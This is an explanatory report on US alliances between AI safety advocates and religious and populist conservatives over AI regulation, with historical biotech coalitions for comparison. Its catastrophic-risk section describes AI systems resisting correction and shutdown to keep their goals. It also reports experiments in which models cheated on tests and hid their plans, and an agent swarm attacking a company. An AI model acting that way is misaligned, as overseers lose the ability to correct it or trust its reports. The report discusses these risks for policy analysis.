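# Alliances between AI safety advocates and the religious and populist right in the United States

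## Who the allies are and what each of them wants

Since 2025, American AI safety advocates have taken the same side as religious conservatives, populist nationalists and Republican state officials in several disputes over artificial intelligence, though they have little else in common. The safety advocates, who include both people and organisations, mainly worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want rules or limits to prevent it. Their allies' complaints about the AI industry mostly concern children, jobs, faith and the power of a few rich companies. Both groups have opposed attempts in Washington to override state AI laws, and some members of each have jointly called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The conservatives come largely from Donald Trump's following, but Trump wants AI built quickly, and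 in September 2026 he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

The safety advocates disagree about how much to ask for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit at the pessimistic end, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Washington groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network ask for safeguards that a legislator of either party could vote for. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that argues for caution, told Woolf in a 2025 interview for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the worries of AI sceptics fall into "two big buckets": acute harms happening now and existential threats later. Most of the conservatives described below became involved because of the present harms.

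### The argument about catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk means mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse AI or because AI systems act against human wishes. Misuse needs little explanation. Loss of control does, and MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the argument in a stark form. Reduced to its steps, it runs like this:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do, and there is no reason for progress to stop at that level. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and developers can add hardware in a way that evolution could not add brain. AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human in three days.
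2. Systems that can carry out long, difficult projects will pursue goals persistently, because finishing such a project means working around whatever gets in the way. This takes no feelings or desires. A chess program has neither, and it still changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it.
3. Developers cannot reliably choose what those goals are. They train a network and check how it behaves, and good behaviour in tests does not reveal what the network has learned to pursue. MIRI's analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar and fat that junk food now exploits.
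4. A capable system with the wrong goal will tend to resist correction. For almost any goal, the system is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on, keeps the goal it has and gains resources.
5. If the system is also more capable than the people trying to stop it, they may lose control for good. Engineers normally learn from failures, and here the first serious failure could be the last.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond soon and forcefully. Few others put it that high. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as giving 10 percent over twenty years on one occasion and more than 50 percent on another. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend)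 at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10 percent. These are personal judgements, and nobody has a method for measuring the risk.

The evidence is better for some steps of the argument than for the argument as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, describes experiments relevant to steps three and four, in which AI models could tell a test from real use, or cheated on a test and learned to hide their plans to do so. The same report holds that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control, and that the evidence cannot settle whether today's behaviour would scale up into such a risk. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack in September when he called for slower development, and worried that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire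 internet within six to twelve months, as Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* recounts. An academic review from October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, and recommends continued monitoring on that basis. A reader can take the argument seriously without accepting MIRI's number, and most politicians who work with safety advocates seem to do roughly that.

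### The groups on the right

Populist nationalists are the anti-elite wing of the American right. Their best-known voice on AI is Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now host of the *War Room* podcast. He objects mainly to the people who own the technology. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he argues that the large AI companies now asking for regulation want a "moat" against competitors and a way to shift their financial risk onto the public. He wants executive action at once and later a regulator, perhaps modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission. Unlike MIRI, he does not want American AI development to stop, but he does want to cut China off from American technology and expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies. In September 2026, he appeared with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to call for curbs on AI. Javaid and Huo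 judged the two men's policy proposals "far apart" in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

Brendan Steinhauser, the campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the evangelical objection starts from Genesis: God made human beings in his image and gave them a special place on earth, and nothing people build should supersede them. Steinhauser has an interest in finding religious allies, so his account deserves some care. The evangelicals' own words were milder. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House asking for caution, but said they did not want the AI revolution to slow down. They wanted it to accelerate "responsibly". The same person often holds both religious and populist objections. Joe Allen, who covers AI for Bannon's podcast and calls himself a heterodox Christian, is much harsher than the ministers.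 He counts the attempt to build something greater than the human mind among "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake.

Catholic conservatives can draw on their church's teaching about work and human dignity. In May 2025, days after his election, Pope Leo XIV gave them a prominent reason to apply that teaching to AI when he told the cardinals that the technology was part of why he had chosen his name.

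Family-policy groups such as the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation concerned with marriage and children, worry about chatbots that take the place of parents and friends, and about companies selling products to children before anyone knows the effects. The worry became more concrete in September 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine testified before Congress about their sixteen-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide that April. They say a chatbot encouraged him, and they are suing OpenAI. Their testimony can distress parents who have no view about superintelligence.

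Republican state officials also complain that Washington is trying to take away their authority to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator and former school counsellor, told Woolf that she wants Texas to stay a "light touch" state for AI companies, but that the country should not "beta-test on our kids". In the summer of 2025 Sarah Huckabee Sanders, governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, sent congressional leaders a letter with sixteen other governors. They endorsed Trump's vision of American AI dominance but rejected the provision that would have restricted their states' authority.

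Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, is closer to the safety advocates than any of these. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), his bill would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the authorities, and it would protect staff who speak up about problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

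### The populist right against the tech right

Trump's coalition also includes the tech right, a group of technology investors, executives and officials who want fast AI development and few rules. Woolf placed Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel in this camp, with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas as an ally in Congress. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, brought the group's views to the White House. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) reports that Sacks attributes alarm about AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Nicastro reports that Trump's allies have also begun to blame effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its donors fund much AI safety work.

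Besides AI, the two wings disagree about immigration and trade with China. Technology companies rely on H-1B visas to hire skilled foreigners, and the populists want fewer such workers. The tech right argues that regulating AI at home would let China win the AI race, but in December 2025 the administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Woodhouse, in *The MAGA Crackup Is Here*, says Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pushed Trump to loosen chip export controls. He argues that populism and "tech right globalism" contradict each other and that their combination was bound to fail. This is a columnist's argument, but it is consistent with Bannon's demand that America sell China nothing.

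The industry can use its money to counter the populists' audience. In August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to oppose politicians sceptical of AI. But the tech right is not united. Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, and two months later he told an interviewer, "I'm not MAGA," according to RadarOnline's *Strap In* (2026).

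Trump's position matters because Republican officeholders have to win primaries, and many primary voters take their lead from him. Political scientists call a signal from a trusted leader an elite cue. Trump gave a strong one on 14 September 2026, when he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and compared it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that the next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, explained to reporters what Trump had meant.

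This made it harder for Republicans to break with Trump than it had been a year earlier. The governors who signed Sanders's letter in 2025 could praise Trump and object to one clause of his bill. A Republican who now warns about losing control of AI is contradicting the president on an issue he has made personal. Allies such as Bannon can help by providing bipartisan cover, which protects a politician when figures trusted by the other party, or by the politician's own voters, back the same position. But Bannon's endorsements of candidates have nowhere near the effect of Trump's.

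The November 2026 midterms may have loosened Trump's hold. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Vice President JD Vance, who is weighing a 2028 presidential run, has stayed close to Trump, whose endorsement he would probably need, according to WPXI's *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses*. On 1 December he came close to the evangelical premise when he told students at a Christian university in Alabama that God gave dominion over the earth "to man. Not a machine", as quoted in The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. In the same speech he echoed the tech right's optimism, predicting that superintelligence would be "just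 fine" so long as people stayed in control of it.

### Preemption, and why state law matters

Preemption is federal action that overrides state law. A valid federal statute prevails over conflicting state law, so Congress can set aside state AI laws by passing a statute, whether or not it replaces them with federal rules. The proposal that angered Paxton and Sanders was a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed it in July 2025.

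The president's powers are weaker. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objections of Alan Butler, a privacy lawyer who argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law this way.

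Safety advocates care about state AI laws because Congress has passed no general AI law, so any broad legal duty for developers to publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents probably comes from a state. An industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, on all sorts of subjects (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Some state legislatures meet rarely. Paxton pointed out that Texas lawmakers had just gone home and would have had to wait two years to respond to a federal ban.

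The partners do not all need the same state laws, however. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would, as introduced in July 2026, stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These duties are among the things safety advocates most want. The bill would not affect state protections for minors, so a family-policy group could accept it. Fiefia objects to its three-year preemption clause ("Three years is a lifetime in AI"), but he too would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would keep stricter state laws in force and override only weaker ones. Obernolte had not endorsed her changes by the start of December.

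### Timeline

- May 2025: Christian ministers write to the White House asking for caution on AI.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.
- 26 August 2025: Technology companies and investors pledge $200 million to two super PACs.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence, with Bannon among the signatories.
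- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: The White House proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- 14 September 2026: Trump calls the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.
- 15 September 2026: Bannon and Bernie Sanders headline the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.
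- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in the House and the Senate.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan proposes letting stricter state AI laws stand.
- 1 December 2026: Vance tells students in Alabama that people must stay in control of the robots.

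## The arguments for and against such alliances

AI safety advocates, religious conservatives and populists can work together to block a measure without agreeing on anything else. Passing a law together is harder because they have to agree on its wording, defend it against amendments and find the votes. Safety advocates who disagree about working with the right often disagree about whether they need a coalition to block laws or to pass them.

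### What political scientists have found

In *Strange Bedfellows*, Phinney (2017) asked how groups with little money gain influence in Washington. She found that organisations lobbying for poor Americans in the years before the 1996 federal welfare reform made up for their lack of resources by working with very different partners, whom they chose issue by issue. Partners can pool what they have, so that one brings members and another brings expertise. Unusual alliances also inform legislators, who seldom know how voters will take a new proposal and learn little from an endorsement by the usual supporters. When groups that normally disagree back a proposal together, legislators can infer that it has support beyond one camp and, because such partnerships are hard to maintain, that the partners are committed to it.

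A Senate vote from the same welfare fight looks much like the later disputes over AI. In September 1995 conservative Republicans wanted to forbid states to raise welfare payments when a mother on welfare had another child, a rule called the family cap. Catholic bishops feared that it would lead poor women to have abortions, and many governors of both parties thought Washington was meddling in their programmes. Twenty Republicans joined all 46 Democrats to strike the clause, 66 to 34, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rejects ‘Family Cap’ in Welfare Reform Debate*. By that January the National Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion organisation, was already fighting provisions it expected to increase abortions (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Religious conservatives were divided, however, as the Christian Coalition, then a powerful organisation of the religious right, wanted the cap.

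The family cap's opponents removed a clause from the 1996 law that ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, but Congress still passed the law over the objections of most groups that lobbied for the poor. Phinney's evidence comes from this one policy area, and nobody can test what would have happened without the coalitions.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She looked at which kinds of interest each coalition united, such as business associations and non-governmental organisations, and whether it got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions did significantly better than uniform ones on issues that many lobbyists were fighting over, but worse on issues that drew few lobbyists. Junk argues that dissimilar partners have trouble cooperating and put their reputations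 at risk. When many lobbyists are involved, the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, because politicians worry about the backlash from a decision with narrow support and the partners have more reason to set their quarrels aside. When few are involved, the partners have less to gain from the effort.

Junk measured salience as attention from lobbyists, but the term usually means how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. AI now has a good deal of both. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But attention varies widely across AI policy issues. A proposal to ban state AI laws draws interest from all sides, while the wording of an audit requirement may matter more for catastrophic risk and draw almost none. Junk's results suggest that a small group of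 specialists would do better alone on issues of the second kind.

Her findings may not apply to the United States, since none of the five countries has a president who can veto a bill on policy grounds. She also measured diversity by type of interest rather than outlook, and a manufacturers' association and a charity may be closer in outlook than MIRI and Steve Bannon. The direction of causation is uncertain too, since groups may find unlikely partners more easily when their position is already popular.

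Researchers disagree about whether coalitions help. *Power to the Partners* (Dwidar 2025) cites four studies that found no connection between coalition work and policy results, or an inverse one, and five that found a positive one. Dwidar spent seven years following more than 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice in American politics. The successful ones combined members with different backgrounds and specialties and had a structure that helped members learn from one another and adapt. Earlier research that she reviews found that coalitions tend to break when partners clash over ideology, priorities or lobbying style, and safety advocates and the populist right differ on all three.

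Interest groups can also cooperate more easily on legislation than on elections. Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found that American interest groups sort into two party camps when they endorse candidates and donate money, but that their alliances on legislation do not simply follow those camps. *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009), The Monkey Cage's discussion of their work, notes that groups may want the same policy for different reasons. A family-policy organisation could therefore lobby alongside safety advocates and, without breaking any promise, campaign against the candidates those advocates prefer.

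### Agreeing without sharing reasons

The best-known account of such partnerships is "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, then at the Federal Trade Commission. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the law closed their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups didn't have to meet, and a politician could please the bootleggers while justifying the vote with the Baptists' moral arguments.

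Yandle thought that regulations last longest when both Baptists and bootleggers support them. The Baptists have reason to be wary of this, because they care mainly that the law exists, while the bootleggers care about the details and will still be paying attention when officials write the exceptions. Marc Andreessen used the model to argue against AI regulation in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, with safety advocates as the Baptists and AI executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. Bannon's complaint about a "moat" is much the same accusation. Within the alliance, both partners look more like Baptists, since neither sells AI. The possible bootleggers are AI companies that would welcome some of the same rules.

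The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less suspicious version in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges often agree on how a case should be decided but disagree about the theory behind the decision, and citizens do the same. Some people may support protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, others because they value stable ecosystems or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine, and they don't have to settle which reason is right.

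Groups with different reasons for concern about AI can easily agree to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. Agreeing on what should come next is harder, because their reasons lead to different policies. A parent who worries about chatbots may want age checks, while MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Although a ban on superintelligence asks for something not to happen, it would need a coalition that can enact laws as well as block them, because a legislature would have to define superintelligence, choose an agency to enforce the ban and decide what to do about other countries.

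Allies who each give their own reasons may also be less persuasive, because they have no common message. *Framing by the Flock* (Junk and Rasmussen, 2019) studied lobbying in the news on 50 issues in five European countries and found that a way of presenting an issue affected an advocate's success when a whole camp of like-minded advocates backed it, but not when individuals voiced it on their own. This finding may not hold in Washington.

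Prison reform offers a more encouraging precedent. *Prison Break* (2016), by David Dagan and Steven Teles, traces how American conservatives came to support alternatives to prison after decades of demanding longer sentences. People whose conservatism nobody doubted did much of the persuading. Chuck Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon, went to prison over Watergate and then founded an evangelical ministry to prisoners. Pat Nolan led the Republicans in the California Assembly before his own conviction. Such reformers could argue that prisons wasted public money, that government had overreached and that sinners could be redeemed. Political psychologists call this moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of values the audience already holds. It worked partly because the people making the case shared those values.

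It also helped that crime had fallen, which made the subject less dangerous for politicians, and that states were short of money. AI, by contrast, is becoming a more heated subject, and a Republican president has taken the other side. Colson and Nolan also came to their views through their own imprisonment and spent years on the cause. Opponents can more easily dismiss a messenger recruited by a safety group, which is one reason disputes over funding matter so much.

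### Counting the votes

An ally's value depends on how many votes advocates still need. A simple majority in the Senate can strike a clause from a bill or pass a budget bill under a procedure called reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 votes because it takes that many to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, which means 67 senators when all 100 vote.

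In July 2025 Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47. The moratorium on state AI laws was part of a budget bill, so Democrats could not filibuster it and needed 51 votes to strike it, including four from Republicans. With only three Republicans, the vote would have tied, and the moratorium would have stayed in unless Vice President Vance had voted to remove it. If Republicans had proposed the moratorium as an ordinary bill, the 47 Democrats could have blocked it alone, because 41 senators can keep a bill from getting the 60 votes it needs to advance.

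According to Lau and colleagues' count of 1 December 2026, the Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans from January 2027. The table assumes that every senator votes and that all Democrats vote together.

| Task in the Senate | Votes needed | Republicans needed, July 2025 | Republicans needed, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a clause or pass a budget bill | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| Pass an ordinary bill | 60 | 13 | 4 |
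| Override a veto | 67 | 20 | 11 |

Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, with three of the 435 seats undecided. Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes, since 218 votes are enough. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes, so they would need 28 to 31 Republicans, depending on who wins the three undecided seats.

These numbers make Republican allies much less valuable for blocking preemption bills. From January, Democrats can defeat such a bill in either chamber on their own if they stay united. They may not, since the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which included limits on state law, had a Democratic co-author. Each Democrat who votes with the industry means one more Republican is needed to block the bill.

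Four Republican senators could decide whether an ordinary bill passes the Senate, and a handful of populists could supply those votes. The number needed could fall to zero, because a Senate majority can change the 60-vote rule. But the bill would still go to Donald Trump, who remains president until January 2029. If he vetoes it, the alliance needs eleven Republican senators and around thirty representatives to override him. Getting his signature looks easier, and one way is to attach the measure to something he wants. In November 2026 lawmakers of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

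The president would have to submit an international treaty to the Senate, where two thirds of the members present must consent, the same share needed to override a veto. Advocates of a worldwide halt therefore need support from many more Republicans than advocates of a reporting law do.

### The dispute among safety advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for the widest possible alliance in *Keep the Coalition Large*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reason that everyone, whatever their other beliefs, has an interest in not being killed by a rogue superintelligence, that preventing one will take cooperation among countries and factions that distrust each other, and that each extra demand drives some people away. In a hypothetical case where 70 percent of people would ban superintelligence and 70 percent of those would also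 ban AI art, a coalition that insists on both has the support of only 49 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore refuse to tie superintelligence to any other issue, and will work with people they oppose on everything else. Their model is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line and negotiated nonproliferation treaties while each still regarded the other as a threat.

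The comparison leaves out that both governments already believed nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Many of the safety advocates' conservative allies object to AI for other reasons and may never have accepted that it could kill everyone. A coalition focused only on superintelligence has to persuade them of that danger, find another reason for them to support a ban, or do without them.

Some campaigners would rather start from the worries people already have. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), John Sherman of the AI Risk Network says that his main concern is extinction but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". By side roads he means jobs, children and data centers. Alex McCoy, who handles relations with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that the organised groups that take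 part will shape the result. A 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer put existential risk last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group, which suggests that a coalition focused only on that risk would attract few people, even if it were open to everyone.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will become an "omnicause" and produce laws that leave out catastrophic risk. He would rather protect the field's reputation for expertise, which is easily damaged. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. However, the quiet expert work that Leicht favors has not secured a general federal AI law either.

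Working with the right also offers safety groups access to the government. The agencies that test AI models, control chip exports and negotiate with China answer to a Republican president, and groups without Republican allies are unlikely to be heard. This argument was strongest when Republicans also controlled Congress, and it depends on those allies having influence over the administration. Bannon has an audience, but Trump's hoax post suggests that Bannon has less influence over the president.

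Supporters of these alliances also hope that Republican allies will keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. Otherwise, cues from political elites could turn one party's voters against regulation, and a law that one party passes alone is at risk when the other returns to power. Leicht, who opposes the populist alliance, nevertheless gives a good argument for having Republican allies. He argues that David Sacks attacks effective altruists more than populists, who are far more hostile to technology, because the Republican party contains "no AI safety senators" and the attacks therefore carry no political risk. If Sacks dismissed worries about jobs and mental health in the same way, Leicht argues, powerful Republicans would turn on him. It seems to follow that a few Republican senators who cared about catastrophic risk would make it politically riskier to ridicule the subject.

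Critics within the safety movement doubt that the populist right has much to offer. They argue that national conservatives mostly want to protect jobs, families and schools, which would limit where people use AI but do little to slow its development. They add that many Democrats already share the views that conservatives and safety advocates have in common, such as distrust of Silicon Valley's power, so conservatives would be useful only as tie-breakers in single campaigns. The critics also expect nationalists to reject joint controls with China, and they suspect that a movement built on loyalty to Trump will drop its partners when he tells it to. Defenders of the alliance reply that allies need not agree about everything, and they welcome support for stopping human-level AI from people with other motives. Some who distrust the populists would still work with religious leaders, whose concern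 for human dignity they find more sincere.

Calling these allies "tie-breakers" may well be accurate, but it is a weak objection because tie-breaking votes can matter in Congress. Four Republicans could have decided the matter in July 2025, and four may decide whether an ordinary bill passes in 2027. The worry about the allies' loyalty is more serious, and Trump's post of September 2026 makes it possible to see which of them stay.

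Allying with the right may also alienate safety advocates' friends on the left. Unions, civil-rights groups and researchers who study bias in AI may refuse to share a platform with Bannon. Losing them would be a serious setback after the midterms, because Democrats will run the committees. It is unclear how likely this is. Bernie Sanders was willing to appear with Bannon, and relations between safety advocates and the left were also poor for other reasons. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the Washington left "think EAs [effective altruists] are the devil", a remark Transformer repeats. If Grossmann and Dominguez are right about how groups behave, elections are the greater danger. A Democrat may accept Bannon's help with an amendment but still not forgive a safety donor who funds Bannon's candidates.

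Leicht's own objection, which he made between the July 2025 vote and the midterms, is that the alliance provokes the tech right and could replace it with something worse. He argues that the tech right has money, expertise and connections but few voters, so it wins mostly on questions that other Republicans do not care about. He expects it to lose ground as AI becomes a more prominent issue, and thinks safety advocates could speed up its fall. Populists would then take over, and Leicht expects them to understand the technology less, sell less of it to friendly countries and slow its adoption in ways that eventually hurt American workers. He also distrusts their interest in safety. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had put safety measures into a Senate bill, but Leicht thought such bills were easy to propose while they had little chance of passing. He adds that outsiders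 can play populists and the tech right against each other while the two pull the Republican party in different directions. He would use this opening to seek a deal in which safety advocates accept federal preemption in exchange for federal safety rules for the most advanced AI.

Leicht was right that AI would become a voting issue and that the tech right's money would not keep it quiet. His prediction about populists in office divides the safety movement because, as he acknowledges, people who want AI slowed down may not mind clumsy rules that slow it. His tactical point assumed a Republican Congress. He allowed in a footnote that the midterms might change the situation, and they have, since Democrats will now decide which bills reach a vote. The deal also requires the tech right's cooperation, and Leicht said he could not ask safety advocates to hold back while the tech right was targeting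 them.

### Four predictions

Votes, surveys and the texts that the allies sign can show which of these expectations hold.

1. The alliance will stop measures more often than it passes them. A federal law that places binding duties on developers of advanced AI, and that passes with populist Republican votes, would count against this. So would repeated defeats in blocking fights.
2. Unlikely partners will help most where lobbying and press attention are heavy, and least in negotiations over technical clauses. If mixed coalitions win obscure audit rules and lose the loud fights, Junk's European pattern does not apply here.
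3. Conservatives will respond better to messengers they already trust than to safety organisations, but the advantage will shrink where Trump has taken the opposite side. Republican concern about losing control of AI that held steady after September 2026 would be evidence against the second half.
4. Catastrophic risk will fade as the allies retell the case for regulation, and the laws they win will deal mainly with children, jobs and state authority. If conservatives instead repeat the argument about losing control in their own words, and ask for laws to match, Sherman's side roads do lead somewhere.

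## Earlier coalitions in biotechnology and technology policy

American religious conservatives had joined secular and left-wing critics of a new technology several times before AI became an issue. As in the AI alliances, the partners distrusted each other and often had different reasons for wanting the same thing. Three of the campaigns described here concerned biotechnology and one the internet. All began long enough ago that the partners' gains and losses are now visible.

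### Patents on genes and animals, 1995

By 1995, Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who ran the Foundation on Economic Trends in Washington, had spent about fifteen years fighting genetic engineering and patents on living things. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that 51 religious leaders and theologians signed his foundation's 1983 letter against altering human germline cells, which pass genes to the next generation. Republican Senator Mark Hatfield put the whole letter into the Congressional Record. In May 1995, Rifkin and a new group of clergy launched the Joint Appeal Against Human and Animal Patenting.

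Rifkin objected to much of what the biotechnology industry did. The clergy mostly welcomed the research but objected to anyone owning the results. The short statement they agreed on hid this difference. William Friend reports in *An Introduction to Genes and Patents* that about 185 religious leaders, including 91 Catholic bishops, opposed patents on "human and animal life-forms" because God had created both. BioCentury's *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995) suggested that the organisers attracted so many signers partly because some of their statements were ambiguous.

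The signers soon had to explain what they meant. Friend, a Catholic bishop, told Catholics to treat human genes and animal genes as separate moral questions, and he valued the appeal mainly as a way to start a discussion. Richard Land and Ben Mitchell of the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, made the same distinction in *Patenting Life*, published in First Things. They held that nobody may own human genes because people bear the image of God. They accepted the ownership of animals but argued that a patent could give one company a monopoly over a whole class of them.

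Staff of the relevant committees told the trade newsletter BioWorld that the appeal had no support in Congress. Even Hatfield, who had once favoured a ban on biotech patents, now preferred a bioethics commission. Only the United Methodist Church had officially opposed such patents. Other clergy had signed as individuals, and the Catholic bishops' lobbying body had taken no part. Rifkin planned to go to Congress or the courts, but the religious groups did not.

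The Southern Baptists went further a month later. Delegates to their annual meeting called for an immediate moratorium on patents for animal and human tissues and genes (Southern Baptist Convention, 1995). Land estimated that about 95 percent voted for it, according to BioCentury's *Baptists start a call for patent moratorium* (1995). He also promised a grassroots campaign. Yet a year after the launch, BioCentury's *Rifkin weaves a new tangled web* (1996) reported that the organisers had announced legislation and major church activity, but neither had appeared.

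The partnership with Rifkin damaged the signers' credibility with some fellow believers. In the opposing essay of First Things' *Patenting Life*, the theologian Ted Peters accused them of misunderstanding patent law and giving religious approval to hostility towards science. He pointed out that Rifkin wanted to make nature sacred again, while Jews and Christians hold that only God is sacred. He also thought the clergy had missed the more urgent problem that insurers and employers might reject people because of their genes. When cloning became the next dispute, Ridenour (1998), in *Cloning Politics Makes for Strange Bedfellows*, warned religious leaders that Rifkin's opposition to technology and capitalism would drown out their own moral concerns.

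A compromise may have been available. In *Patented Genes* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), Mark Sagoff argued that companies wanted protection for their investments and did not want to be called the creators of life. Congress had already given plant breeders commercial monopolies without treating them as inventors. Sagoff proposed doing the same for genes, but Congress never did.

Religious opponents of gene patents won part of what they wanted in court eighteen years after their 1995 appeal. The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (2013), the Southern Baptists' policy arm, filed a brief supporting a challenge to patents on two genes linked to breast cancer. This put it on the same side as the American Civil Liberties Union and a feminist health collective. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that naturally occurring human genes cannot be patented (Kesselheim, Cook-Deegan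 and colleagues, *Gene Patenting*, 2013). The judges decided a question of patent law, and nothing suggests that the 1995 appeal swayed them. But the Southern Baptists had voted on a position of their own, and they were still arguing for it long after Rifkin's coalition had faded.

### The campaign to ban human cloning, 2001 to 2003

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned human embryo in a womb to develop into a baby. In research cloning, scientists would take stem cells from the embryo, destroying it, to study or treat disease.

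Abortion opponents wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning because they regard the embryo as a human life. Some feminists and left-wing critics of biotechnology wanted the same ban because they feared a trade in women's eggs and parents choosing their children's traits. *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (Willing 2001) describes activists from both sides of the abortion debate lobbying together for a bill by Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican. The bill would have punished either kind of cloning with ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

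The partnership divided feminists. Judy Norsigian, recruiting for the Council for Responsible Genetics, a group critical of biotechnology, persuaded Naomi Klein and a few other feminists to join. Katha Pollitt, a columnist at the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, called Norsigian's fears "nutty", according to National Journal.

On 31 July 2001 the House voted 249 to 178 against a substitute that would have allowed research cloning, and then passed a full ban on human cloning by 265 to 162. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for limits on human genetic technologies, counted twelve liberal Democrats among the supporters, eight of whom had perfect voting records on abortion rights. Their votes made support for the bill look broader, but it would have passed comfortably without them.

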